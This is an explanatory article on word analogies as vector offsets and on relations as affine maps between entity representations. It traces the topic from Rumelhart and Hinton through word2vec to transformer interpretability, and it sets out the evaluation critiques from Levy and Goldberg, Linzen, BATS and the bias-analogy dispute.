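# Word analogies as vector offsets and relations as affine maps between entity representations

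## How a relation can be written as an operation on vectors

Neural networks compute with numbers, so a network that handles language represents each word as a vector, a list of typically a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. In 2013, a program called word2vec made it widely known that subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a vector close to the one for *queen*. It is as if adding one fixed vector led from any ordinary word to its royal counterpart. A relation such as "capital of" or "plays the instrument" might then correspond to a single simple operation that takes the vector for the thing asked about and gives the vector for the answer.

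Researchers have since looked for such operations in databases of facts, in image generators and inside large language models. They have mostly tried adding a fixed vector (an offset) or multiplying by a matrix and then adding a fixed vector (an affine map), with partial success. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found affine maps that worked for most subjects in about half of the 47 relations they tried. Their standard example is the fact that Miles Davis plays the trumpet, which has a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet).

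### Embeddings, cosine and hidden states

An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a word, an entity or an image. Training sets its numbers, and a single coordinate seldom has a meaning that a person could name. What carries meaning is position relative to other vectors: words that occur in similar contexts end up near each other. The usual measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

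$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Length drops out, so (1,2) and (2,4) have a cosine of exactly 1. The course notes *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026) give the usual reason for the choice, that direction matters more than magnitude for meaning.

In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, a word has more than one vector. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting embedding for each, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector at every position, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. A hidden state is the vector at one position after a given layer. The hidden state at "Davis" in "Miles Davis" can therefore contain information about the trumpeter that the token's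 starting embedding lacks. After the last layer, the output layer rescales the hidden state at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction.

For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", Hernandez and colleagues use an intermediate layer's hidden state at the last token of the name as the subject's vector. The object's vector is the last-layer hidden state that the output layer decodes as "trumpet". In word2vec, the vectors for *king* and *queen* come from the same table, but in a transformer, an operation that links the subject's vector to the object's has to replace all the computation in the layers between them.

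### Offsets, linear maps and affine maps

Write $s$ for the subject's vector and $o$ for the object's. The candidate forms of a relation are

- an offset, $o = s + b$,
- a linear map, $o = Ws$,
- an affine map, $o = Ws + b$.

Each relation has its own matrix $W$ and vector $b$, which are the same for every subject. An offset is an affine map in which $W$ is the identity matrix, and a linear map is one in which $b$ is zero.

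A two-dimensional example shows how an offset solves an analogy. If *man* is at (1,0), *king* at (1,2) and *woman* at (3,0), then *king* − *man* = (0,2), and adding this offset to *woman* gives (3,2). If *queen* is at (3,2), the four points form a parallelogram. In the notation $a : a^* :: b : b^*$, with *man* as $a$, *king* as $a^*$ and *woman* as $b$, the missing word $b^*$ should lie at $a^* - a + b$. (Here $b$ is a word, not the fixed vector in the formulas above.) The parallelogram's other pair of equal sides gives the offset (2,0), which solves *man* : *woman* :: *king* : *queen*.

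A linear map cannot reproduce even the offset (0,2). It would have to send (1,0) to (1,2) and (3,0) to (3,2), but (3,0) is three times (1,0), so any matrix that sends (1,0) to (1,2) sends (3,0) to (3,6). An affine map can reproduce any offset by using the identity matrix and adding the offset vector.

The offset has a worse limitation. Apply it to two subjects and subtract:

$$(s_1+b)-(s_2+b)=s_1-s_2.$$

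Adding the same offset $b$ to every subject vector leaves the differences between them unchanged. Suppose two musicians, at (1,2) and (5,2), both play the trumpet. They are 4 apart before and after the addition, so no choice of $b$ sends both to the trumpet's vector. The matrix with rows (0,0) and (0,1) sends both to (0,2), because it sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the second. The first coordinate could represent birthplace, or anything else irrelevant to the instrument, which the matrix removes. This step cannot be undone, because (0,2) does not determine which musician it came from.

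The algebra rules out an exact offset for any relation in which distinct subjects share an object, but an approximate offset may still give the right answers, and whether it does has to be measured. In practice, tests count an answer as correct if the right word is nearest to the predicted vector or the right token gets the top score. If the instruments lie far apart and the two trumpeters lie close together, one offset can bring both trumpeters nearer to *trumpet* than to any other word. When an output layer computes the scores, it multiplies by its own matrix, so $b$ can raise the scores of all instruments while information already in $s$ picks out the trumpet.

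None of the three forms can return two objects for one subject, because each is a function that maps one vector to one vector. For a person with two aunts, the relation "aunt" therefore produces only a single vector.

An affine map is more flexible than an offset because it has more adjustable numbers. In 1,000 dimensions, an offset has 1,000, and one example pair fixes them all, while an affine map has about a million. If the subjects' vectors are in general position (no coincidental alignments), some affine map will fit any 1,001 subject–object pairs perfectly, even if the objects have been shuffled at random. A good fit on the pairs used for fitting is therefore no evidence that the relation is affine, and the map has to be tested on subjects that were not used to fit it.

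### Parallelograms and family trees before word2vec

The parallelogram comes from psychology. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, proposed that people solve an analogy by locating the ideal point $a^* - a + b$ in a mental space and choosing the option nearest to it. They took the space from earlier work by Nancy Henley, who had asked people to rate how dissimilar 30 mammals were and fitted the ratings into three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness. Thirty-five students then ranked four options for each of 30 problems, such as rat : pig :: goat : ?. They ranked the option nearest to the ideal point first 70.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and the farthest option first 4.6% of the time.

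Their second experiment tested the model's prediction that two different analogies with the same ideal point should draw the same answers. Gorilla : deer :: bear : ? and beaver : sheep :: dog : ? are such a pair. Over twelve pairs, the answers differed more than the model predicted, with a chi-squared statistic of 109.7 against an expected 60. Rumelhart and Abrahamson blamed a few odd items and accepted the model as a first approximation. That seems fair, though even without the two worst comparisons the statistic was 84 against an expected 54. They acknowledged that the model doesn't fit hierarchies, since the word *animal* has no obvious place among the mammals, and they did not offer the parallelogram as a general theory of analogy.

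The space in that work came from people's ratings, but in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) used a neural network that learned its own vectors. The data were two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people and twelve relations such as father, aunt and nephew. Given a person and a relation, the network had to output the other person. Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got all four of the remaining facts right in one run and three in another. Of the six numbers that represented each person, one was mainly for nationality, one for generation and one for branch of the family, although the input included none of this information. A relation in this network was still a second input, which further layers of nonlinear units combined with the first, and not yet an operation on vectors.

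Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, made it one. Every concept is a vector, every relation is a matrix $R$, and $Ra$ should land on the vector of the right answer. Training adjusts the vectors and matrices together. Simply minimising the distance between $Ra$ and the answer $c$ fails, because the whole system can shrink to zero, where all distances vanish. So they maximised the probability of the right answer in competition with every other concept $v_i$:

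$$P(c \mid Ra)=\frac{e^{-\|Ra-c\|^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|Ra-v_i\|^2}}.$$

Their warm-up problem shows that a matrix can represent a relation that an offset cannot. It uses the digits 0 to 9 with addition modulo 10, so that 9 + 3 = 2. If the digits sit around a circle at steps of 36 degrees, "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which carries 4 (at 144 degrees) to 7 (at 252 degrees). No offset can represent modular addition exactly, because adding 1 ten times returns to the starting digit, while adding a nonzero vector $b$ ten times moves the point by $10b$. Trained on 70 of the 90 possible facts, the system learned a solution equivalent to the circle and completed all 90 correctly.

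On Hinton's family trees, Paccanaro and Hinton's linear relational embedding correctly answered all twelve held-out facts using vectors of only three numbers. They report that older networks typically made one or two errors with only four facts held out. But the family trees are tiny and perfectly regular, and training adjusts the vectors so that matrices can represent the relations.

The trees also include Colin, who has two aunts, Jennifer and Margaret. After training on all the facts, multiplying Colin's vector by the aunt matrix gave a point 1.61 from Jennifer and 1.65 from Margaret, with the next person 3.06 away. Ranking people by distance recovers both aunts, but the point matches neither exactly. *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding* explains that the product can equal several answers only if their vectors coincide, which would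 make the aunts indistinguishable. Paccanaro and Hinton therefore attached a probability model to each relation, which can spread its answer over several people or return "don't know".

Matrices can also represent the order in which relations are applied, because matrix products generally change when the order does. *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2001) gives the example of inferring that Giovanni is Alberto's uncle because he is the brother of Alberto's father. Offsets would put Alberto's uncle (his father's brother) and his father (his brother's father) at the same point, because vectors have the same sum in either order.

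The 2000 system had no $b$ term. Hernandez and colleagues added one but kept the name, so in work on language models a linear relational embedding (LRE) is an affine map.

### Recovering an answer, regular geometry, and what the model computes

Paccanaro and Hinton's system produces its answers by multiplying by its matrices, so we know it uses them. Word2vec and the transformers learned their vectors by predicting text, and researchers later fitted an offset or a matrix to those vectors. With these models, it is easy to confuse three claims that need separate evidence.

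One claim is that the operation recovers the answer, which is tested by applying it to each subject, taking the nearest word or the top token, and counting how often this is right. Another is that the geometry is regular, meaning that the offsets of different pairs are close to equal, or that one affine map lands near the objects of new subjects. Either claim can hold without the other. In the two-dimensional example, suppose we move *queen* from (3,2) to (3.5,1). The step from *woman* to *queen* is now little more than half as long as the step from *man* to *king* and points 27 degrees away from it, so the four words are far from forming a parallelogram. Yet *queen* is still the word nearest to (3,2), and the analogy counts as solved. If *queen* is instead at (3,2.2) and some other word is at (3.1,2.1), the two steps are nearly equal, but the other word is nearer to (3,2) and the answer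 is wrong.

The remaining claim is that the model itself uses this geometry when it produces the answer. A high score or a tidy parallelogram doesn't establish this, because a matrix might be able to recover a fact from a hidden state even if the model gets its answer by another route. Testing the claim requires intervening on the model. Hernandez and colleagues therefore score their maps in two ways. Faithfulness, which tests recovery, is the share of subjects for which the affine map gives the same top token as the full model. To measure causality, they run the map backwards to find a change to the vector for Miles Davis that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", make that change inside the model, and let the remaining layers run. The causality score is the share of such edits after which the model's top token is the intended one.

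A successful edit is good evidence that the later layers respond to the directions found using the map. It is weaker evidence that those layers compute something close to a single matrix multiplication, because a nonlinear computation could respond to the edit in the same way.

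## The word2vec analogy experiments of 2013

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig first reported the *king* and *queen* result in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), using vectors from a recurrent neural network rather than word2vec. A recurrent neural network is an older kind of language model that processes a text one word at a time. Mikolov, Chen and colleagues then introduced two simpler networks, skip-gram and continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). These required little enough computation to train on billions of words. Word2vec is the software they released for training both networks.

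### Learning vectors from neighbouring words

Skip-gram turns a text into pairs of neighbouring words. In "the ferry to Oslo left at noon", with a window of two words on each side, *Oslo* forms pairs with *ferry*, *to*, *left* and *at*. Each word $w$ has two vectors: $v_w$, which becomes its embedding, and $v'_w$, which represents it as a neighbour of another word. Training adjusts these vectors so that the dot product $v'_c\cdot v_w$ is large when the word $c$ tends to occur near $w$.

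The first version of skip-gram predicted each neighbour from the entire vocabulary, which is expensive even with shortcuts. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced this with negative sampling, in which the network only has to tell real pairs from random ones. For each real pair $(w,c)$, the program draws $k$ random words $n_1,\dots,n_k$ and adjusts the vectors to increase

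$$\log\sigma(v'_c\cdot v_w)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-v'_{n_i}\cdot v_w),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ converts a dot product into the probability that a pair is real. The first term grows as the dot product of $w$ and its true neighbour increases, and the sum grows as the dot products of $w$ and the random words decrease. Goldberg and Levy point out in *word2vec Explained* (2014) that without the random words, training could give every word the same vector, with a dot product of about 40 between any two, and rate every possible pair as real. Paccanaro and Hinton had to prevent a similar collapse in their system.

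Two adjustments limit the influence of very common words. The program draws random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 10,000 times as common as another comes up only 1,000 times as often. It also discards each occurrence of a word with frequency $f$ with probability $1-\sqrt{t/f}$, where $t$ is typically about $10^{-5}$. A word that makes up 5% of the text loses 98.6% of its occurrences. The program discards these occurrences before it forms the pairs, so the remaining words move closer together, and *Oslo* may be paired with words that were originally outside its window.

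Words that share many neighbours should end up with similar vectors, because training pulls them towards the same $v'$ vectors. Goldberg and Levy call this explanation "very hand-wavy" and write "We don't really know" about why the method produces good vectors.

This training uses no analogies. The network gets no list of capitals, and the objective never subtracts one word's vector from another's or even compares two embeddings directly, since every dot product is between a $v$ and a $v'$. However, Mikolov and colleagues state in *Efficient Estimation* that they developed the new networks to maximise accuracy on these vector operations, so skip-gram's good performance on them is partly by design.

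### The two test sets

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig's test, known as the MSR set (for Microsoft Research), has 8,000 questions, all about grammatical forms. They cover adjectives (*good* : *best* :: *smart* : *smartest*), nouns (*dog* : *dog's* :: *cat* : *cat's*) and verbs (*work* : *worked* :: *accept* : *accepted*).

The Google set, released with *Efficient Estimation*, has 19,544 questions. Of these, 8,869 are semantic and cover five relations: common capital cities, all capital cities, currencies, American cities and their states, and family words that differ in gender. The other 10,675 are syntactic and cover nine relations, such as comparatives and past tenses.

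Mikolov and colleagues wrote lists of word pairs by hand and combined the pairs two at a time, so a list of 23 pairs gives 23 × 22 = 506 questions. Gao, Bian and Liu (2014), in *WordRep*, count only 573 pairs used in the whole set of questions. The two lists of capitals supply 5,030 questions, or 57% of the semantic part, so "semantic" accuracy mostly measures accuracy on capitals.

An answer counts as correct only if it is exactly the expected word, so a synonym counts as an error. The program chooses from the entire vocabulary, often hundreds of thousands of words, so random guessing would almost never succeed.

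### 3CosAdd, step by step

The standard method for answering these questions later got the name 3CosAdd. For London : England :: Baghdad : ?, it works as follows.

1. Scale every word's vector to length 1.
2. Compute *England* − *London* + *Baghdad*.
3. Compute the cosine between the result and every word in the vocabulary.
4. Remove *London*, *England* and *Baghdad* from the candidates.
5. Return the remaining word with the highest cosine.

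In symbols, with $V$ for the vocabulary, the answer is

$$\arg\max_{x\in V\setminus\{a,a^*,b\}}\cos(x,\;a^*-a+b).$$

The fourth step matters because $a^*$ and $b$ are themselves part of the sum and often lie very close to it.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, tested this question on skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia. The method returned *Mosul*, a large Iraqi city, instead of *Iraq*.

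### Accuracy in 2013

The best models did better on most questions in the Google set than on that one. *Efficient Estimation* compares four networks with 640-dimensional vectors, trained on the same 320 million words. CBOW reverses skip-gram's task and predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Network | Google, semantic | Google, syntactic | MSR |
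|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9 | 36 | 35 |
| Feedforward network | 23 | 53 | 47 |
| CBOW | 24 | 64 | 61 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 | 56 |

Vectors from a recurrent network, the type in which Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had found the regularity, gave correct answers to about a third of the syntactic questions and very few of the semantic ones. Skip-gram's advantage was entirely on the semantic questions, where it got more than twice as many right as any other network. Trained on six billion words of news with 1,000 dimensions, it got 66.1% of the semantic questions and 65.1% of the syntactic questions right, compared with 57.3% and 68.9% for CBOW.

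All these models predate negative sampling. *Distributed Representations* tested it on a billion words of news with 300-dimensional vectors. Using 15 random words per pair, skip-gram scored 58% on semantic and 63% on syntactic questions. The older training method, hierarchical softmax, scored 40% and 53% on the same text. Discarding common words changed the negative-sampling scores to 61% on both parts and cut training from 97 minutes to 36. The vector geometry used to solve analogies therefore depends a good deal on training details with no obvious connection to them.

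When Mikolov and colleagues averaged the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one, the accuracy of their best models rose by about 10 percentage points. We would expect this if each pair's offset were a shared vector plus noise, because averaging reduces the noise.

They also printed sample answers and judged about 60% of them correct. Given copper : Cu, their model completed zinc with *Zn* and gold with *Au*, but uranium with *plutonium*. Given Microsoft : Ballmer, it completed Google with *Yahoo*. Both wrong answers are closely associated with $b$ (uranium and Google), as *Mosul* is with *Baghdad*.

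### Three similarities instead of one offset

Levy and Goldberg explained such errors by expanding the formula. If all vectors have length 1, a cosine between two words is just their dot product, so

$$\cos(x,\;a^*-a+b)=\frac{\cos(x,a^*)-\cos(x,a)+\cos(x,b)}{\|a^*-a+b\|}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate $x$, so it does not affect the ranking. 3CosAdd therefore adds each candidate's similarities to *England* and *Baghdad*, subtracts its similarity to *London*, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

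With the skip-gram vectors, *Mosul* has cosines of 0.130 with *England*, 0.141 with *London* and 0.755 with *Baghdad*, which gives 0.130 − 0.141 + 0.755 = 0.744. *Iraq* has 0.153, 0.130 and 0.631, which gives 0.654. *Iraq* is more similar to *England* and less similar to *London*, the two comparisons that should identify a country, but together these give it an advantage of only 0.034. *Mosul* scores higher overall because its cosine with *Baghdad* is 0.124 larger.

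Levy and Goldberg's alternative, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides where 3CosAdd adds and subtracts:

$$\arg\max_{x\in V\setminus\{a,a^*,b\}}\frac{\cos(x,a^*)\,\cos(x,b)}{\cos(x,a)+\varepsilon},$$

with $\varepsilon=0.001$ to avoid division by zero. This is the same as adding and subtracting logarithms, so what counts is the ratio between two candidates' cosines and not the difference. *Mosul*'s cosine with *Baghdad* is 1.20 times that of *Iraq*. *Iraq*'s cosine with *England* is 1.18 times that of *Mosul*, which almost cancels this lead, and *Mosul*'s greater similarity to *London* then tips the balance. *Iraq* wins by 0.737 to 0.691.

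Cosines between skip-gram vectors can be negative, which makes products meaningless, so in their experiments Levy and Goldberg first converted each cosine to $(1+\cos)/2$. With the cosines above, this conversion gives *Mosul* the higher score again, 0.87 to 0.83, because it turns small cosines with a large ratio between them into similar numbers near one half. The example shows why multiplication can help, but the version they ran on skip-gram would still have got it wrong. On the full test sets, however, 3CosMul improved skip-gram's scores by four to five points.

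They also tested a method called PairDirection, which ignores nearness and looks for the word $x$ whose step from $b$ points most nearly in the direction of $a^*-a$:

$$\arg\max_{x\in V\setminus\{a,a^*,b\}}\cos(x-b,\;a^*-a).$$

If the four words formed an exact parallelogram, the right answer would have a cosine of 1 and rank first. The table gives each method's percentage of correct answers with skip-gram vectors and with vectors of word counts.

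| Method | Skip-gram, MSR | Skip-gram, Google | Counts, MSR | Counts, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairDirection | 9.3 | 14.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3CosAdd | 54.0 | 62.7 | 29.0 | 45.1 |
| 3CosMul | 59.1 | 66.7 | 56.8 | 68.2 |

PairDirection's low scores show that most of these parallelograms are far from exact. For man : woman :: king : ?, Levy and Goldberg expect PairDirection to find something feminine but not necessarily royal. The method works better when the candidates are already close to the words in the question. On a third test, SemEval, where the task is to rank given word pairs in 79 relations, PairDirection scored 45% with skip-gram vectors, compared with 38% for 3CosAdd.

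### Analogies in plain word counts

The count vectors in the table involve no neural network. Each has one coordinate for every combination of a neighbouring word and its position (one or two places to the left or right), roughly 760,000 coordinates in all. The coordinate for word $w$ and context $c$ is the pointwise mutual information (PMI),

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)P(c)},$$

with negative values replaced by zero. It is positive when the two occur together more often than chance predicts. Most coordinates are zero (the median word has 415 that are not), hence the name "sparse" vectors.

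With 3CosAdd these vectors are much less accurate than skip-gram, but with 3CosMul they roughly match it and are slightly ahead on the Google set. Count vectors have no negative entries, so their cosines need no conversion, which may partly explain why they gain so much more from the switch to 3CosMul. The next table breaks down the Google set, with pair and question counts from Gao and colleagues and 3CosMul accuracies, rounded to whole percentages, from Levy and Goldberg.

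| Relation | Example pair | Pairs | Questions | Skip-gram | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | Athens : Greece | 23 | 506 | 91 | 99 |
| All capitals | Astana : Kazakhstan | 116 | 4,524 | 78 | 93 |
| Currency | Angola : kwanza | 30 | 866 | 15 | 11 |
| City and state | Chicago : Illinois | 68 | 2,467 | 57 | 65 |
| Family (gender) | brother : sister | 23 | 506 | 76 | 60 |
| Adjective to adverb | apparent : apparently | 32 | 992 | 24 | 14 |
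| Opposite | possibly : impossibly | 29 | 812 | 37 | 29 |
| Comparative | great : greater | 37 | 1,332 | 86 | 78 |
| Superlative | easy : easiest | 34 | 1,122 | 57 | 63 |
| Present participle | think : thinking | 33 | 1,056 | 63 | 65 |
| Nationality adjective | Switzerland : Swiss | 41 | 1,599 | 89 | 91 |
| Past tense | walking : walked | 40 | 1,560 | 66 | 49 |
| Plural noun | mouse : mice | 37 | 1,332 | 72 | 76 |
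| Plural verb | work : works | 30 | 870 | 71 | 56 |

Accuracy varies far more between relations than between the two kinds of vector. No single offset can take every city exactly to its state, because the 68 cities are in at most 50 states and some must share one. Skip-gram still got 57% of the city and state questions right, so an approximate offset, or just the right mix of similarities, is often enough.

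Many of the errors repeat the same few words. Levy and Goldberg found that 39% of skip-gram's errors were words it gave wrongly at least ten times for the same relation. For example, it wrongly answered *Fresno* to 82 city-and-state questions.

### What researchers took the results to show

In *Distributed Representations*, Mikolov and colleagues wrote that learned word vectors "explicitly encode many linguistic regularities and patterns", and that many of these take the form of "linear translations", meaning fixed offsets. They illustrated this by plotting the vectors of countries and their capitals, reduced from 1,000 dimensions to two. They also noted that vectors from recurrent networks, which are highly nonlinear, did better on analogies when the networks were trained on more text, which suggested to them that even nonlinear models tend to learn linear structure.

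The gain from averaging ten pairs supports the claim that a relation has a fixed offset, but PairDirection's scores suggest that the offsets of different pairs are only roughly similar.

The claim still spread quickly. In *Word2Vec*, a column about why the work attracted so many citations, Church (2016) calls the *king* and *queen* analogy the work's "hook", since anyone could download the program and see *queen* ranked first. He also found that only two of the top ten candidates were feminine and singular.

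Levy and Goldberg concluded that the skip-gram network preserves regularities already present in how words occur together, rather than creating them. They based this on count vectors, which support analogies about as well as skip-gram does. In these vectors, the strongest contexts of *king* are names of monarchs, while *woman* and *queen* share feminine names and the pronouns "she" and "her". Solving an analogy then means changing one aspect of a word, such as gender, and keeping another, such as royalty.

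## What the analogy score measures: controls and stricter tests

A word can lie near $a^*-a+b$, the target point of 3CosAdd, just because it lies near $b$, so high accuracy is weaker evidence for a shared offset than it appears. To find out how much weaker, Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed the offset from the calculation and counted the questions that the program still answered correctly.

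### Answers without the offset

For the analogy *debug* : *debugging* :: *scream* : ?, Levy and Goldberg's expansion shows that 3CosAdd adds each candidate's cosines with *debugging* and *scream* and subtracts its cosine with *debug*. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *screaming* has cosines of 0.10 with *debugging*, 0.04 with *debug* and 0.75 with *scream*, and that the runner-up, *shriek*, has 0.02, 0.05 and 0.60. *Screaming* wins by 0.81 to 0.57. Nearly all of its score comes from its similarity to *scream*, because *debug* and *debugging* are similar and their contributions almost cancel. If we reverse the offset and add *debug* − *debugging* instead, *screaming* still wins, by 0.69 to 0.63, so the program has only found the nearest neighbour of *scream*.

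Linzen tried three baselines that drop or reverse the offset:

- Ignore-a returns the word nearest to $a^*+b$.
- Only-b returns the word nearest to $b$.
- Add-opposite returns the word nearest to $b-(a^*-a)$, so it moves in the wrong direction.

All of them exclude the input words as possible answers, as 3CosAdd does. He ran them on the Google set with skip-gram vectors trained on the same text with windows of two, five or ten words on each side. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

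| Window | 3CosAdd | Ignore-a | Only-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 | 24 |
| 10 | 58 | 32 | 25 |

With the wider windows, the program gets a little over half as many questions right without $a$ (Ignore-a) as with it, and about two-fifths as many using $b$ alone. Ignore-a still has a clue to the relation, because $a^*$ shows what kind of word to look for. For example, the word most similar to both *Greece* and *Oslo* may well be *Norway*.

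The vectors trained with the narrowest window have the lowest 3CosAdd accuracy but the largest lead over the baselines, so they give the best evidence for consistent offsets.

3CosAdd beat the baselines on every relation, but by very different margins. Plurals are the extreme case. With the five-word window, Only-b got 70% of them right, and even Add-opposite got 45%. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) points out that 3CosAdd improved on Only-b by only about ten points. The offset from singular to plural may still be regular, but these questions provide little evidence of it because most plurals are already the nearest neighbours of their singulars. Accuracy on superlatives is better evidence because the baselines did poorly on them.

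Linzen also ran every question backwards. The reversed question *debugging* : *debug* :: *screaming* : ? uses the same offset with its sign changed, so both directions should be equally easy if the four words form a parallelogram. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. On cities and states it fell from 69% to 17%, partly because the test accepts only one city per question, although several are good answers for California given Illinois : Chicago. Accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% on common capitals, where each question has only one good answer. Across relations, the changes in 3CosAdd's accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the changes in Only-b's. Much of the difference between directions therefore depends on how often the right answer is the nearest neighbour of $b$, which has nothing to do with the offset.

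### Harder relations

The Google set also covers few relations, and many of its questions are about capitals. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, compiled a more balanced set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which combine into 98,000 questions. Ten relations are inflectional (forms of the same word), ten derivational (new words made with a prefix or suffix), ten lexicographic (the relations a thesaurus records, such as synonyms and opposites) and ten encyclopedic (facts about the world). For the grammatical relations, BATS excludes words that can be more than one part of speech, such as *walks*. Where several answers are right, it accepts them all, so both *mammal* and *canine* are correct for the class that *dog* belongs to.

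Vectors trained with GloVe, which fits them to word co-occurrence counts, scored 80.4% on the Google set but only 28.5% on BATS. Count vectors compressed to 1,000 dimensions averaged 22.1%. The table shows the easiest and hardest relations of each type for the count vectors.

| Type | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | student : students, follow : following (both 71%) | following : follows (20%) |
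| Derivational | create : recreate (24%) | life : lifeless (0%) |
| Lexicographic | up : down (33%) | player : team (0%) |
| Encyclopedic | Athens : Greece (77%) | fox : den (0%) |

Capitals are a very favourable example of a semantic relation. The next best encyclopedic relation, between countries and their languages, reached only 28%, and the one between animals and their young reached 2%. The wrong answers were often words closely related to an input word. Given cherry : red, the program completed *potato* with *potatoes* instead of *brown*.

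Word vectors can contain a relation even when 3CosAdd scores low on it. Rogers and colleagues compared 3CosAdd with LRCos, a method from the team behind BATS that uses no offset. To find *queen*, for example, LRCos trains a classifier on words such as *sister*, *wife* and *woman*, then looks for a word that is close to *king* and that the classifier puts in the same group as those words. On the same GloVe vectors, LRCos got 44.3% of BATS right and 3CosAdd got 26.1%. LRCos has the advantage of learning from many examples, while 3CosAdd gets only one, but the vectors clearly contain some relations that 3CosAdd misses.

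### Distance and irregular offsets

Rogers and colleagues then grouped the BATS questions by the cosine between $b$ and the right answer $b^*$. With Google's word2vec vectors, trained on Google News, just over half of the questions had a cosine below 0.5, and 3CosAdd got about 3% of these right. It got 27% right for cosines between 0.5 and 0.6, 58% between 0.6 and 0.7, and 79% above 0.7. Accuracy also rose with the cosine for GloVe vectors.

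The trend alone does not show that offsets are irregular. LRCos also does much worse on distant answers, and inflected forms of a word could have both close vectors and regular offsets. A better test keeps $b$ and $b^*$ fixed and changes only the example pair. Rogers and colleagues did this for *marry* : *remarry* with ten other verbs, and only *apply* : *reapply* gave the right answer. *Acquire* : *reacquire* gave *fiancée*, *engage* : *reengage* gave *eloped*, and *discover* : *rediscover* gave *marrying*. Since the distance from *marry* to *remarry* was the same each time, the ten offsets must differ enough to change the answer. But the margins were small. For example, *eloped* had a cosine of 0.52 with the target point and *remarry* had 0.51.

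They doubt that a better corpus would solve this. The prefix *re-* may make a verb more likely to occur near words like *again*, but there is no reason for the increase to be the same for every verb.

### Allowing the input words as answers

When Linzen allowed 3CosAdd to return the input words, the nearest word was $b$ in 93% of cases and $a^*$ in another 5%. Rogers and colleagues compared the restricted and unrestricted versions on BATS with GloVe vectors, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers for each.

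| Type | 3CosAdd | 3CosAdd, inputs allowed | LRCos | LRCos, inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 59.5 | 10.5 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| Derivational | 8.2 | 0.3 | 29.0 | 30.7 |
| Lexicographic | 10.2 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Encyclopedic | 26.3 | 10.8 | 45.1 | 44.5 |

Without the restriction that excludes input words as answers, 3CosAdd loses most of its accuracy, while LRCos hardly changes. The restriction can also lower scores, because the right answer to some questions is an input word. Given snow : white, for example, 3CosAdd cannot complete *sugar* with *white*.

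Rogers and colleagues took the result to mean that the offset is usually too short to move the point away from $b$. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found that this is wrong, since the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The trouble is their direction. Write $o_a=a^*-a$ and $o_b=b^*-b$ for the two offsets, and scale all word vectors to length 1. The right answer outranks $b$ if

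$$(b+o_a)\cdot b^* > (b+o_a)\cdot b,$$

which rearranges to

$$o_a\cdot o_b > 1-\cos(b,b^*).$$

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of $o_b$. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition reduces to $\cos(o_a,o_b)>\tfrac12$, so $b^*$ can outrank $b$ only if the offsets point within 60 degrees of each other, whatever their shared length. In the Google News vectors, Fournier and colleagues found that the average cosine between two offsets of the same relation was 0.295 for inflectional relations and lower for every other type.

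So the offsets are usually too far from parallel for the literal method to work. But an average cosine of 0.295 is well above chance, because two random directions in 300 dimensions seldom have a cosine above about 0.12. Allowing the input words as answers makes the test so strict that it would miss an approximate shared direction. Excluding them is reasonable up to a point, since, as Linzen remarks, a person solving the analogy would rule them out too. He objects that the program's success is then due to this rule as well as to the geometry.

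### The dispute over biased analogies

The same rule affected a well-known claim about gender bias. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reported the analogy in its title as an output of the Google News vectors, along with *father* : *doctor* :: *mother* : *nurse*. Such analogies, especially *man* : *doctor* :: *woman* : *nurse*, became the standard illustration of bias in word embeddings.

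Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, objected that the program could not have given the unbiased answer, *doctor*, because it was barred from returning its inputs. When they reran the queries on the same vectors with the inputs allowed, 3CosAdd completed *man* : *doctor* :: *woman* : ? with *doctor* and *man* : *computer programmer* :: *woman* : ? with *computer programmer*. With the inputs barred, the first query gives *gynecologist*, or *nurse* if *he* and *she* replace *man* and *woman*.

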